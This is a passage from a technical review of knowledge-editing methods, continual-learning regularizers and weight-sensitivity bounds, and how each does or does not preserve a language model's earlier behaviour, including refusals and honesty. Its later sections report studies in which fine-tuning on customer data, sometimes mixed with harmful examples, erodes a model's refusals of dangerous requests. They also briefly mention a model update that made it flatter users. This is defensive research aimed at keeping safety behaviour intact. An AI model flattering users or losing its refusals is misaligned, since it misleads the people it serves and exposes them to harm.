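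The projection is also probably not what makes AlphaEdit work. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, inspected the default projection for Llama-3-8B and found it almost equal to the identity matrix, which would leave an update unchanged. Only a few dozen of more than 14,000 directions exceeded the threshold. Switching the projection off hardly changed the scores for edit success and specificity over most of the range they tested. The scores depended instead on a penalty on the squared size of the update, which Fang and colleagues had included to keep the calculation stable. Performance collapsed when this penalty was very weak, and strengthening it largely restored the scores. AlphaEdit's good results therefore seem to come mostly from an ordinary step-size penalty, which the theorem does not cover.

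A stricter projection doesn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the projection removed more directions, specificity rose but edit success fell sharply, because storing the new facts required some of the removed directions. Their method drops the projection and weights the size penalty by Fisher information. It raised specificity on Llama-3-8B from 73.3% to 75.7%.

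Even a good projection can fail when developers combine edits. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, consider hospitals or banks that each edit a shared model without revealing their edits. An existing merging method multiplies each institution's update by a matrix of weights M before adding the updates together. The merged update acts on MK₀ instead of K₀, and MK₀ can point in directions that the individual updates were free to change. With 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, split among ten institutions, about 14% of the merged update (measured by its norm) lay outside the null space. Edit success fell from 97.1% to 79.7%, and specificity from 64.4% to 60.2%. Simple averaging would preserve the constraint, and so does a merging rule that Sugawara and Okada designed to match AlphaEdit's formula.

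How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the original edit-success and specificity scores, but the method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Gemma-2 gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in only 45% of cases, and its specificity had dropped from 86% to 55%. This is probably because Gemma-2 rescales the output of the feed-forward block before passing it on, while AlphaEdit assumes that a change in W simply adds to what later layers receive.

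### Weights that grow with each edit

As edits accumulate, leakage grows, and so do the norms of the edited matrices. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, tracked these norms in Llama-3-8B over 10,000 edits. The norms kept rising throughout, reaching more than ten times their original size under MEMIT and about twice under AlphaEdit.

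This growth helps the edits but harms the model's performance on other tasks. A language model's final internal state is the sum of the outputs of all its layers, so a layer with larger outputs has more influence on the answer. Before editing, the feed-forward block in layer 8 supplied about 1% of the total norm of these outputs. After 10,000 edits, it supplied 7% under AlphaEdit and almost 40% under MEMIT, where the edited layers together supplied 85%. The edited layers override the others, including those the model needs for unrelated tasks, which Gupta and colleagues call "importance hacking".

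Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the growth speeds up. For the simplest edit, the smallest change described above, the squared norm of W changes by exactly

(‖v₁‖² − ‖Wk₁‖²) / ‖k₁‖².

The matrix W grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. The editor finds the new value by adding a correction to the old value, and a larger W gives longer old values. Each edit therefore enlarges W and lengthens the next new value, which enlarges W further. The measured squared lengths of both values rose roughly in proportion to ‖W‖², and the new value's rose faster. Under those conditions the norm grows exponentially. If each edit multiplied the squared norm by 1.001, the norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 2,000 edits and 12 times after 5,000.

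Limiting each update does not necessarily break this loop. A penalty on the update slows the growth, and a fixed cap on its length makes growth at most linear, but neither pulls the matrix back towards its original size. Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead rescale every new value to the average length of new values in the unedited model. Once W has grown so much that the old value is longer than this, the next edit shrinks the matrix, so the norm stays bounded under their assumptions. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT collapsed at 400 edits without rescaling and at about 1,500 with it. AlphaEdit collapsed at about 4,000 edits without rescaling, but with it did not collapse over the entire CounterFact dataset of 20,877 edits.

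Several norm limits make edits less effective. Liu, Liu and Li tried to control MEMIT's growth by doubling λ to 30,000, by protecting randomly chosen keys, and by deleting the smallest entries of each update. All three reduced the growth somewhat but clearly worsened editing performance. By contrast, rescaling left MEMIT's success rate unchanged and raised AlphaEdit's by one percentage point in a test of 1,000 separate edits, each starting from the original model. Performance fell only in the quarter of cases where rescaling shortened the values most, with MEMIT's success rate dropping by 0.8 points and its score on paraphrased questions by 2.8. However, the anchor is a fixed length taken from the original model and may suit some kinds of edit poorly.

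Gupta and colleagues use two milder measures. They add a penalty on the squared change in the matrix to MEMIT's objective, and they stop the search for a new value as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable. The original search continues well past that point. Before editing, Llama-3-8B gave correct facts an average probability of 0.49. After editing with MEMIT, it gave the inserted facts an average of 0.77, which early stopping lowered to 0.41. With both measures, the model kept its performance on six general benchmarks through 10,000 edits.

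### Protecting earlier edits

The most successful recent methods also protect facts already edited. This history-aware approach adds the keys of past edits to the set of old keys, so each new update avoids them too. Liu, Liu and Li prove that it changes the weights less in total than treating every edit separately. Where a new edit overlaps with earlier ones, the method removes the overlap instead of adding to it. The theorem assumes that no two updates oppose each other, meaning their inner product is never negative.

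BetaEdit combines this idea with a repair for leakage. It restores MEMIT's penalty on old outputs inside AlphaEdit's projection, and recalculates the projection every 1,000 edits to cover the facts edited so far. After 10,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, 73% of the new facts were still the model's top answer, while history-aware versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored zero. When Liu, Liu and Li removed either the penalty or the recalculation, Llama-3-8B failed completely by 5,000 edits.

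Their results depend on each edit having a different subject. If the editor stores a fact at the last word of the prompt, such as "is", many edits share nearly the same key and interfere with one another. In that setting, history-aware editing of Llama-3-8B succeeded on only 55% of edits after 300, and the model had broken down by 2,000. Several edits about the same person, which a developer would need to make when correcting a biography, would cause similar trouble.

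*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) updates the projection after every batch by removing the directions that the latest keys use. In exact arithmetic, this protects every earlier edit. However, the method ignores very small components for numerical stability, and its bound on the resulting error adds up over the steps until it reaches 1. Two projections can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1 rules nothing out. A matrix with about 14,000 input directions also cannot exactly protect more than about 14,000 independent keys, and once it protects that many, it has no room for new edits.

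EvoEdit still preserved earlier edits much better in practice. Lyu and colleagues retested the first 100 edits after 2,000 edits. The success rate on those early edits had dropped by 53% under AlphaEdit and by 2% under EvoEdit.

The table compares long runs on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact. The combination of a norm penalty and early stopping comes from Gupta and colleagues.

| Method | Number of edits | Edit success (%) | Specificity (%) |
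|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 7.2 | 89.8 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 66.8 | 51.8 |
| Norm penalty and early stopping | 10,000 | 88.8 | 60.1 |
| EvoEdit | 10,000 | 98.3 | 63.9 |
| Rescaled values | 20,877 | 98.0 | 60.4 |

These scores compare the probabilities of two answers, the correct one and the one that the edit inserted for a different subject. A model too damaged to distinguish them scores about 50% on both measures, as the model edited with MEMIT does. The unedited model's specificity is about 40 points above guessing, while the best method in the table is 14 points above. The newer methods largely preserve the edits and general benchmark performance, but they lose about two thirds or more of the model's advantage over guessing on neighbouring facts.

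### What locality scores measure

A locality score can depend heavily on which questions are sampled. CounterFact's questions are about closely related subjects. After an edit to Michael Jordan's sport, for example, the model might be asked which sport Kobe Bryant plays. ZsRE, the other standard dataset, uses a question about a random unrelated fact. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits with each dataset. AlphaEdit's specificity fell by 22 percentage points on CounterFact but rose slightly on ZsRE, from 31.9% to 32.6%. The edits also differ, since CounterFact inserts falsehoods, but a developer who looked only at ZsRE would conclude that the edits had no side effects.

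A model's score on a general benchmark can also stay nearly level while its accuracy on neighbouring facts falls sharply. Llama-3-8B edited with BetaEdit scored 60.1 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after 300 edits and 57.4 after 10,000. Under BetaEdit's stricter scoring, which requires the correct answer to be the most probable one, specificity (accuracy on neighbouring facts) fell by more than half, from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits.

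Some other answers ought to change after an edit, but both kinds of test also assume that they should stay the same. If an edit lowers the maximum daily dose of a medicine from 4 grams to 3, the maximum number of 500-milligram tablets should fall from eight to six. A model that still outputs eight is inconsistent and possibly dangerous, though it would pass a locality test. The RippleEdits benchmark tests for such consequences. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model's answer about the profession of Prince's sibling should then change, while its answers about unrelated facts about Prince should not.

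Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on RippleEdits with GPT-J. On average, the methods correctly updated 63% of the facts that should have followed from the edit, but they also changed 65% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit updated 67% of the implied facts but changed 71% of the facts that should have stayed the same. These effects came from single edits, not from an accumulation of edits. The damage was greater where the keys of the facts meant to stay the same were close to the edited key or to each other, though this is only a correlation.

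The way these methods store facts makes such damage likely. MEMIT takes the key from the last word of the subject. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" does not depend on the words that follow. "Michael Jordan was born in" therefore produces the same key, and the edited matrix returns the same altered value for both prompts. Whether the model still gives the same birthplace depends on how later layers use that value, which no constraint on W controls. CounterFact's questions about other athletes cannot detect this problem.

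Huang and colleagues propose planning the changes to related facts together and refusing an edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers. Their method improved the scores for both implied and preserved facts by at least 7%. The method requires a list of the related facts before the edit, so it protects only the consequences that the developer or an automated procedure has identified.

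Scores based on probabilities can also miss incoherent writing. Suresh and Hariharan matched AlphaEdit's published success and specificity scores after 2,000 edits, but the edited models often wrote incoherent text. A fault in the published code explained part of this, and correcting it fixed the unedited models but not the edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the remaining incoherence came from another fault or from the editing itself.

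They also measured refusals, which few studies of editing do. XSTest mixes dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B's score stayed stable up to about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits and then dropped sharply, although the edits were ordinary facts unrelated to safety. By then its edit success had also fallen to about 49%, no better than guessing, and its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. In this experiment the loss of proper refusals was part of a general collapse, which a developer would probably notice.

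## Regularizers that protect earlier learning

Continual learning faces the problem of model editing on a larger scale, because the model learns whole tasks in sequence and must keep its earlier skills. Ordinary training on a new task often causes forgetting because it changes weights that older tasks depend on, and nothing in the new data restores them.

Mixing old data into the new training largely prevents a model from forgetting earlier tasks, but developers may no longer have the old data, and storing and replaying all of it becomes impractical as tasks accumulate. Regularizers instead penalize departures from a stored summary of the old tasks.

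### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known regularizer is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced. Suppose training on an old task A ended at the weights θ\*. At a minimum the slope of the old loss is zero, so nearby the loss depends on the squares and products of the changes:

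L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ\*) + ½ (θ − θ\*)ᵀ F (θ − θ\*).

F is the Fisher information matrix, which matches the curvature of the loss near a minimum. For n weights it has n² entries, far too many to store, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number Fᵢ per weight. Training on a new task B then minimizes

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²,

where λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reach the same formula through Bayes' rule. What the old data imply about the weights becomes the prior for the new task, and they approximate that prior by a bell curve centred on θ\*. They compare the penalty to a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to the old task.

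Since KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, the penalty is also a rough estimate of λ times the KL divergence between the old and new models on the old task's inputs. EWC uses the change in weights to estimate the change in outputs, without keeping any old data. It relies on large networks having many weight settings that solve a given task, so at least one that solves B is probably close to θ\*.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the image pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. EWC reduced the forgetting and still let the network learn new tasks. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting with EWC, though new tasks were learned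 slightly less well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on ten Atari games, each worth at most 1 point of the total score. Agents without EWC stayed below 1 in total, while those with EWC learned several games but did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the Fisher estimate by adding random noise to the weights of an agent that had learned a single game. Noise confined to directions that have no effect according to the estimate should have left the score unchanged, but it lowered the score as much as noise shaped like the changes EWC permits. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

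### Why a penalty is not a limit

Even with a perfect Fisher estimate, EWC does not limit how far a weight can move. Take a model with a single weight θ. The old task's loss is lowest at θ = 0, and the penalty weight λF is 9. The new task's loss is lowest at θ = 1 and has curvature a. Training minimizes

(a/2)(θ − 1)² + (9/2)θ².

Setting the derivative, a(θ − 1) + 9θ, to zero gives θ = a/(a + 9). The weight stops at 0.1 if a is 1 and at 0.92 if a is 100. The damage to the old task is proportional to θ², so it is about 84 times as great in the second case, although the penalty coefficient is the same.

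To keep the weight at 0.1 when a is 100, a developer would have to raise the penalty weight from 9 to 900. That requires knowing in advance how strongly the new data will pull on the weight, which a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data usually doesn't know. A hard constraint of θ ≤ 0.1 would hold for every a. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use this idea in the certified regions of weights they propose.

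### Deriving the penalty from what must stay the same

Derivations of EWC usually begin with the curvature of the old loss. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, begins by choosing a quantity that new training must leave unchanged, and then approximates that requirement near the old weights. Suppose the quantity is the loss on each old example. If gᵢ is the gradient of that loss for example i, a small change δ in the weights alters it by about gᵢᵀδ. Penalizing the squared changes gives

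(λ/2) × average of (gᵢᵀδ)².

This is EWC as developers commonly implement it, before they discard the off-diagonal entries. The gradients use the correct labels from the data, whereas the true Fisher matrix averages over the outputs the model would produce.

The derivation shows that the penalty gives little weight to examples the model classifies correctly and confidently, which is a weakness. For a classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw output scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label, which is close to zero for these examples. With two classes and otherwise equal sensitivities, an example that the model gets right with 99% probability counts 2,500 times less than one it gets right with 50%, whereas the factor would be 25 with the true Fisher matrix. Examples with a high loss, including mislabelled ones, dominate the penalty instead.

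This is a bad property for protecting safe behaviour. A well-trained model may begin its refusal of a dangerous request with 99.9% confidence, and the penalty would then do almost nothing to protect that refusal. The small gradient means only that a tiny change in the weights would barely affect the loss, and later training can still make a larger change.

Wiest's improved version divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient. The penalty then measures how far an old output moves in the direction that changes its loss, regardless of how steep the loss is there. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image-classification benchmark, by 2.00 percentage points over EWC, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 3.07. In tests that also covered language, forecasting and image generation, versions of the method matched or improved on EWC. The penalty is still an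 approximation near the old weights, and it protects only the quantity the developer chose.

### Protecting outputs or gradients instead

A developer can also penalize changes in the outputs directly. Li and Hoiem (2016) do this for image classifiers in *Learning without Forgetting*, without using any old data. They first run the original network on every image for the new task and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes. Then they train the network to predict the new labels while reproducing those probabilities. For example, if a network trained to recognize objects is now learning to recognize scenes, it is penalized for changing the object probabilities it gives to each kitchen photograph.

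The method preserved old skills much better than ordinary fine-tuning and performed about as well as training on the old and new data together. Li and Hoiem found that the choice of distance measure between outputs made little difference. They acknowledge that the new images may be a poor sample of the old task's inputs. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because training computes it only on the current prompts.

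Gradient projection uses stored old examples to restrict the direction of each step. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, apply one such method, A-GEM, to refusals. At each step it computes the gradient g of the loss on the new data and the gradient s of the loss on the stored safety examples. If gᵀs is negative, a step that helps the new task would raise the safety loss, so the method replaces g with

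g − (gᵀs / ‖s‖²) s.

The result is perpendicular to s. For example, if g is (−1, 2) and s is (1, 0), the step follows (0, 2).

A-GEM ensures only to first order that the loss on the stored examples does not rise, although Alssum and colleagues write that it formally ensures this. If the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along the permitted direction, a step of length 0.01 raises it by 0.005. A-GEM can block later steps that would raise the loss further, but it does not undo this rise. If earlier training ended exactly at a minimum of the safety loss, the gradient s is zero there and A-GEM does not restrict the first step. Adam's rescaling can also turn the projected step back towards the direction that the projection removed.

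Like AlphaEdit's projection, this method does not limit the length of the step. Developers can also use projection in reverse, treating general abilities as the old skill and protecting them while a model trains on safety data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this with 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models.

### What theory proves for linear models

In linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs and training minimizes the squared error, a regularizer can prevent forgetting completely. The loss on the old data is quadratic, so its minimum and full curvature matrix contain everything the old data imply about the weights. A penalty built from them can replace the old data without approximation.

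Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, prove a version of this for a series of tasks that share the same true weights but have noisy labels. Their best penalty matrix adds up the covariance matrices of the old tasks' inputs, weighted by the amount of data. In each direction, the expected squared error of the estimated weights is then

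σ² / (σ²/e₀ + I),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, e₀ is the initial error and I is the information that all tasks so far have provided about that direction. With σ² and e₀ both at 1, and 9 units of information from each task, the error falls from 1 to 0.1, then to 0.053 and then to 0.036. New tasks never make the estimate worse, and the final error is about the same as if all the data had been available at once. A penalty of equal strength in every direction can be worse by any factor, even with only two weights and two tasks. It must either restrict a weight that the old task revealed little about or leave a well-estimated one exposed to noise.

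The full matrix is impractical for large models, since a model with 7 billion weights would need about 49 quintillion entries. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) therefore studies penalties whose matrix has entries only on its diagonal, and also training with no penalty but a limited number of small steps per task. If the tasks' true weights are random draws around a common centre, the best fixed step size for T tasks shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln T)/T. The best step size for 1,000 tasks is then about 3% of the best for 10. Smaller steps stop the noise in recent tasks from displacing what the model learned from earlier ones. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the best step size for small neural networks shrank in the same way. When the true weights instead oscillated in a regular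 cycle, the best step size did not shrink towards zero.

*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) proves that if tasks arrive in random order and the penalty grows on a suitable schedule, the expected average loss over all tasks is at most proportional to 1/k after k tasks, which is the best possible rate. The best earlier guarantee of this kind, for training without a penalty, was proportional to 1/k^(1/4). Ignoring constant factors, the new bound after 10,000 tasks is 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for the earlier one.

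This theorem assumes that a single setting of the weights solves every task exactly, which excludes the conflicts that matter most for safety. If a model learns from a customer's data to comply with requests it used to refuse, no setting of the weights can fit both that data and the original safety data. Zhao and colleagues note that continual learning might not work at all if the tasks' true weights differ greatly. The theorem also assumes that tasks arrive in random order, which may not hold when an attacker can choose the next task.

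### Why the proofs do not cover deep networks

In a deep network the old loss is not quadratic, so its curvature changes as the weights move. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored Fisher matrix therefore becomes less accurate as training continues. A direction that was harmless at θ\* may be harmful later in training.

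Keeping only the diagonal adds another error, because it ignores how weights act together. Suppose the old loss is half the square of the sum of 1,000 weights, all of which start at zero. If every weight rises by 0.001, the true loss rises by 0.5, but the diagonal estimate is only 0.0005. If half of the weights rise by 0.001 and the other half fall by 0.001, the true loss doesn't change, but the diagonal estimate is still 0.0005. De Haan and colleagues derive an approximate bound on forgetting for EWC that accordingly grows in proportion to the number of weights, so it offers little assurance for a model with billions of them.

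They also identify a failure that better curvature estimates would not fix. When old and new classes share one output layer, training on each example of a new class lowers the scores of the old ones. The size and direction of this interference depend on the example, but the effect of a weight penalty does not depend on the input, so the penalty can offset the average interference but not the variation around it.

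Linear theory has some relevance to deep learning, since Levinstein and colleagues note that very wide networks can train almost linearly. But to apply the theory to a particular fine-tuning run, a developer would need evidence that the run stays nearly linear.

### Which distance predicts forgetting

Without a theorem to rely on, researchers can test which measure of change best predicts forgetting in practice. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. The models trained by reinforcement learning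 forgot much less than supervised models that performed equally well on the new task.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small experiment that they could repeat many times. They trained a network to classify clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many output distributions solved the task perfectly. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. They fitted a curve to the results for each measure of change. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

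| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the old model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the new model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Euclidean weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Euclidean change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

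The Fisher-weighted distance is essentially the one that EWC penalizes, and Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task's inputs. The distance still predicted forgetting less well than a KL divergence that uses no old data. Some networks moved far in weight space without forgetting, and others forgot after small movements. With the language models, the KL divergence gave a lower but still substantial R² of 0.71.

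The strongest evidence that this is more than a correlation is an experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly correct labelling of the digits was closest in KL divergence to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning tends to find such nearby solutions because it trains on the model's own answers, to which the model already assigns fairly high probability. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, it converges to the closest policy that always earns the reward. They have no explanation for why a large KL divergence on one task damages performance on another, and they did not test the relationship on the largest models.

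In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they found a much weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU or the number puzzle Countdown. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the tasks a model had not been trained on, including two safety datasets. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forgetting and KL divergence was 0.52. Squaring that gives 0.27, which is only roughly comparable with the R² values above because those came from fitted curves.

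The table shows their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The supervised runs used correct answers from either a larger Llama model or the starting model.

| New task | Training | KL divergence | Average drop elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU | Supervised, own initial answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
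| Countdown | Supervised, larger model's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown | Supervised, own initial answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | Reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Within each task, the supervised run with the larger divergence forgot less. The differences between tasks were even greater. A KL divergence limit of 3 would have allowed a run that lost 14 points and ruled out one that lost less than a point. Divergence may be a useful warning sign when a developer compares runs on the same task, but these results give no threshold that is safe for every task.

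Chen and colleagues attribute the better retention to training on the model's current answers. Removing the KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.05, made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data. Lowering the learning rate, the most direct way to take smaller steps, reduced forgetting in supervised training too, but the model then did not reach the same performance on the new task, even with more passes.

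A small average drop can still hide a large loss in one skill. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on MMLU by reinforcement learning lost an average of 0.2 points on the other five datasets. A ten-point loss on one safety dataset and gains of 2.25 points on each of the other four would give the same average.

### Refusals and honesty as earlier skills

These methods all treat refusal like any other previously learned skill. They protect it only if the examples used to compute the Fisher matrix, the recorded outputs or the stored gradients include refusals.

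Alssum and colleagues tested this by treating safety as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. They fine-tuned models from the LLaMA2, Mistral and Gemma families on mathematics, sentiment classification or code, sometimes with harmful examples mixed in. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models comply with harmful requests more often, even when the data were harmless. EWC, Learning without Forgetting, A-GEM and the other continual-learning methods they tried all reduced this effect. Dark Experience Replay worked best. It stores dangerous prompts with the safe model's raw output scores and penalizes changes in those scores, so it measures distance in outputs on the inputs where a change would be dangerous.

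A method can do better than ordinary fine-tuning and still fail to preserve safe behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that EWC and gradient clipping were not enough to preserve it over a series of fine-tuning tasks. The examples with the largest gradients did the most to return the models to their behaviour before safety training. Leaving those examples out preserved safety well in Qwen models but helped only modestly in LLaMA-3.1. Harmful training examples are harder to protect against than ordinary forgetting because they directly contradict the old behaviour. They correspond to a large *a* in the one-weight example, where the new task overrides the penalty.

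Protecting refusals also requires examples of them, and the original safety data are usually unavailable, even for models with public weights. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model generate substitute safety data, then mixed these into the fine-tuning data. This greatly reduced the loss of safety and left performance on the new task about the same.

Honesty is harder to specify with examples than refusal is, because dangerous requests are a fairly definite kind of situation, while honesty matters in almost every conversation. Stored answers to factual questions may protect those facts without protecting a model's willingness to tell a user that a business plan is bad. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, no test in its launch process tracked sycophancy, so a regularizer built from those tests would probably have contained few examples of candid disagreement. There is also less evidence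 for honesty than for refusals. Alssum and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, and only one of the six benchmarks used by Shenfeld and colleagues tested truthfulness. Even with well-chosen examples, a regularizer preserves the old model's behaviour, so it would help to preserve any existing tendency to flatter users.

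## Whether a small change in weights means a small change in outputs

Gradient clipping, norm penalties and EWC all limit changes in the weights, so they can protect behaviour only if small changes in the weights cause small changes in the outputs. This is the first half of premise 2. It holds for short enough steps, since a network's outputs usually vary smoothly with its weights. But existing proofs give useful guarantees only for steps far shorter than those taken in training.

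### Lipschitz bounds

A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if, for any two arguments a and b,

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ K × ‖a − b‖.

The smallest K for which this holds is the function's Lipschitz constant. If K is 10, changing the argument by 0.001 changes the output by at most 0.01.

A small bound on how strongly a language model's outputs respond to its weights would be valuable, because it would limit how much a small weight change could alter the probability of any answer. The model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If no score changes by more than c, no token's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2c). With c at 0.0001, no 500-token answer could become more than about 1.1 times as likely, however rare it was. The KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities is also at most 2c. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement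 Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit on KL divergence for policies that convert action values into probabilities in this way.

f can be treated as a function of the model's input, with the weights fixed, or of the weights, with the input fixed. Lipschitz bounds for neural networks usually limit how much the output changes with the input, but limits on training steps require a bound on how much it changes with the weights. The two are related because the effect of changing an early weight depends on how strongly later layers respond to their own inputs. For example, if a network multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, raising w₁ by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 × w₂ × x. Since w₂ can be arbitrarily large, no single K covers all possible weights, and a bound on sensitivity to weights has to apply to a limited range of them.

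A matrix's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The simplest way to bound a network's sensitivity to its inputs is to multiply the norms of all its layers. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) uses similar reasoning for changes in the weights. In a chain of ten matrices with norm 2, changing the first by 0.01 could change the output by as much as 0.01 × 2⁹, or about 5, for an input of length 1. If the matrices had norm 1, the limit would be 0.01. According to *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026), bounds like these are essential to one family of proofs about how well networks perform on new data.

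### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, while enforcing a bound on how sensitive their outputs are to changes in their inputs (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*). A standard transformer has no such bound because of its attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. To enforce one, the researchers rescaled the attention, removed the normalization layers and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

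Their largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict internet text. In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly, and an activation is a value the network computes internally.

| Limit on matrix norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5 | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5 | 160 |
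| None (standard model) | None | 39.4 | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 was much less accurate than the standard one. Matching the standard model required an upper bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text. A bound that large gives no practical guarantee, because the input would have to change by less than 10^−266 to ensure that the output changed by no more than 0.01. Single precision, a common number format in training, cannot represent anything between zero and about 10^−45.

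However, the bound can be much larger than the network's true sensitivity. The product of the norms equals the true constant only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one matrix doubles the first component of a vector and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For a hundred such pairs, the bound is about 10^60 and the true constant is still 1.

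Newhouse and colleagues think their bounds may be loose in this way, because the largest activation they saw over 393,000 tokens was only 160. This evidence is indirect, since a network with small activations can still be sensitive. Calculating the exact constant is computationally hard, so nobody knows how far below 10^264 it lies. The bounds were more informative for small image classifiers. Two networks both had about 45% accuracy, but one had a bound of 15 and the other 7,619. When the researchers altered the images to cause errors, the network with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger changes.

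### Direction matters more than length

A Lipschitz constant describes the most sensitive direction, and other directions can be far less sensitive. If the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in another, the local Fisher formula gives a KL divergence of 5 nats for a step of length 0.1 in the first direction and 0.000005 nats for the same step in the second. To stay below 0.01 nats, a step can be about 4.5 long in the flat direction but only about 0.0045 in the steep one. A length limit that is safe in every direction therefore rules out almost all the harmless steps.

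In a large model, a random step has almost no component along any one steep direction. If one direction out of a billion has a curvature of 1,000 and the rest have 0.001, a random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.000005 nats on average, almost the same as a step along a flat direction.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by equal distances in different directions, then retested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. In random directions, the scores stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed, a pattern they call a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left the refusal score unchanged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Over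 7 billion weights, this is a step of length about 840. When they searched for the most damaging direction instead, every ability collapsed at the shortest distance they tested.

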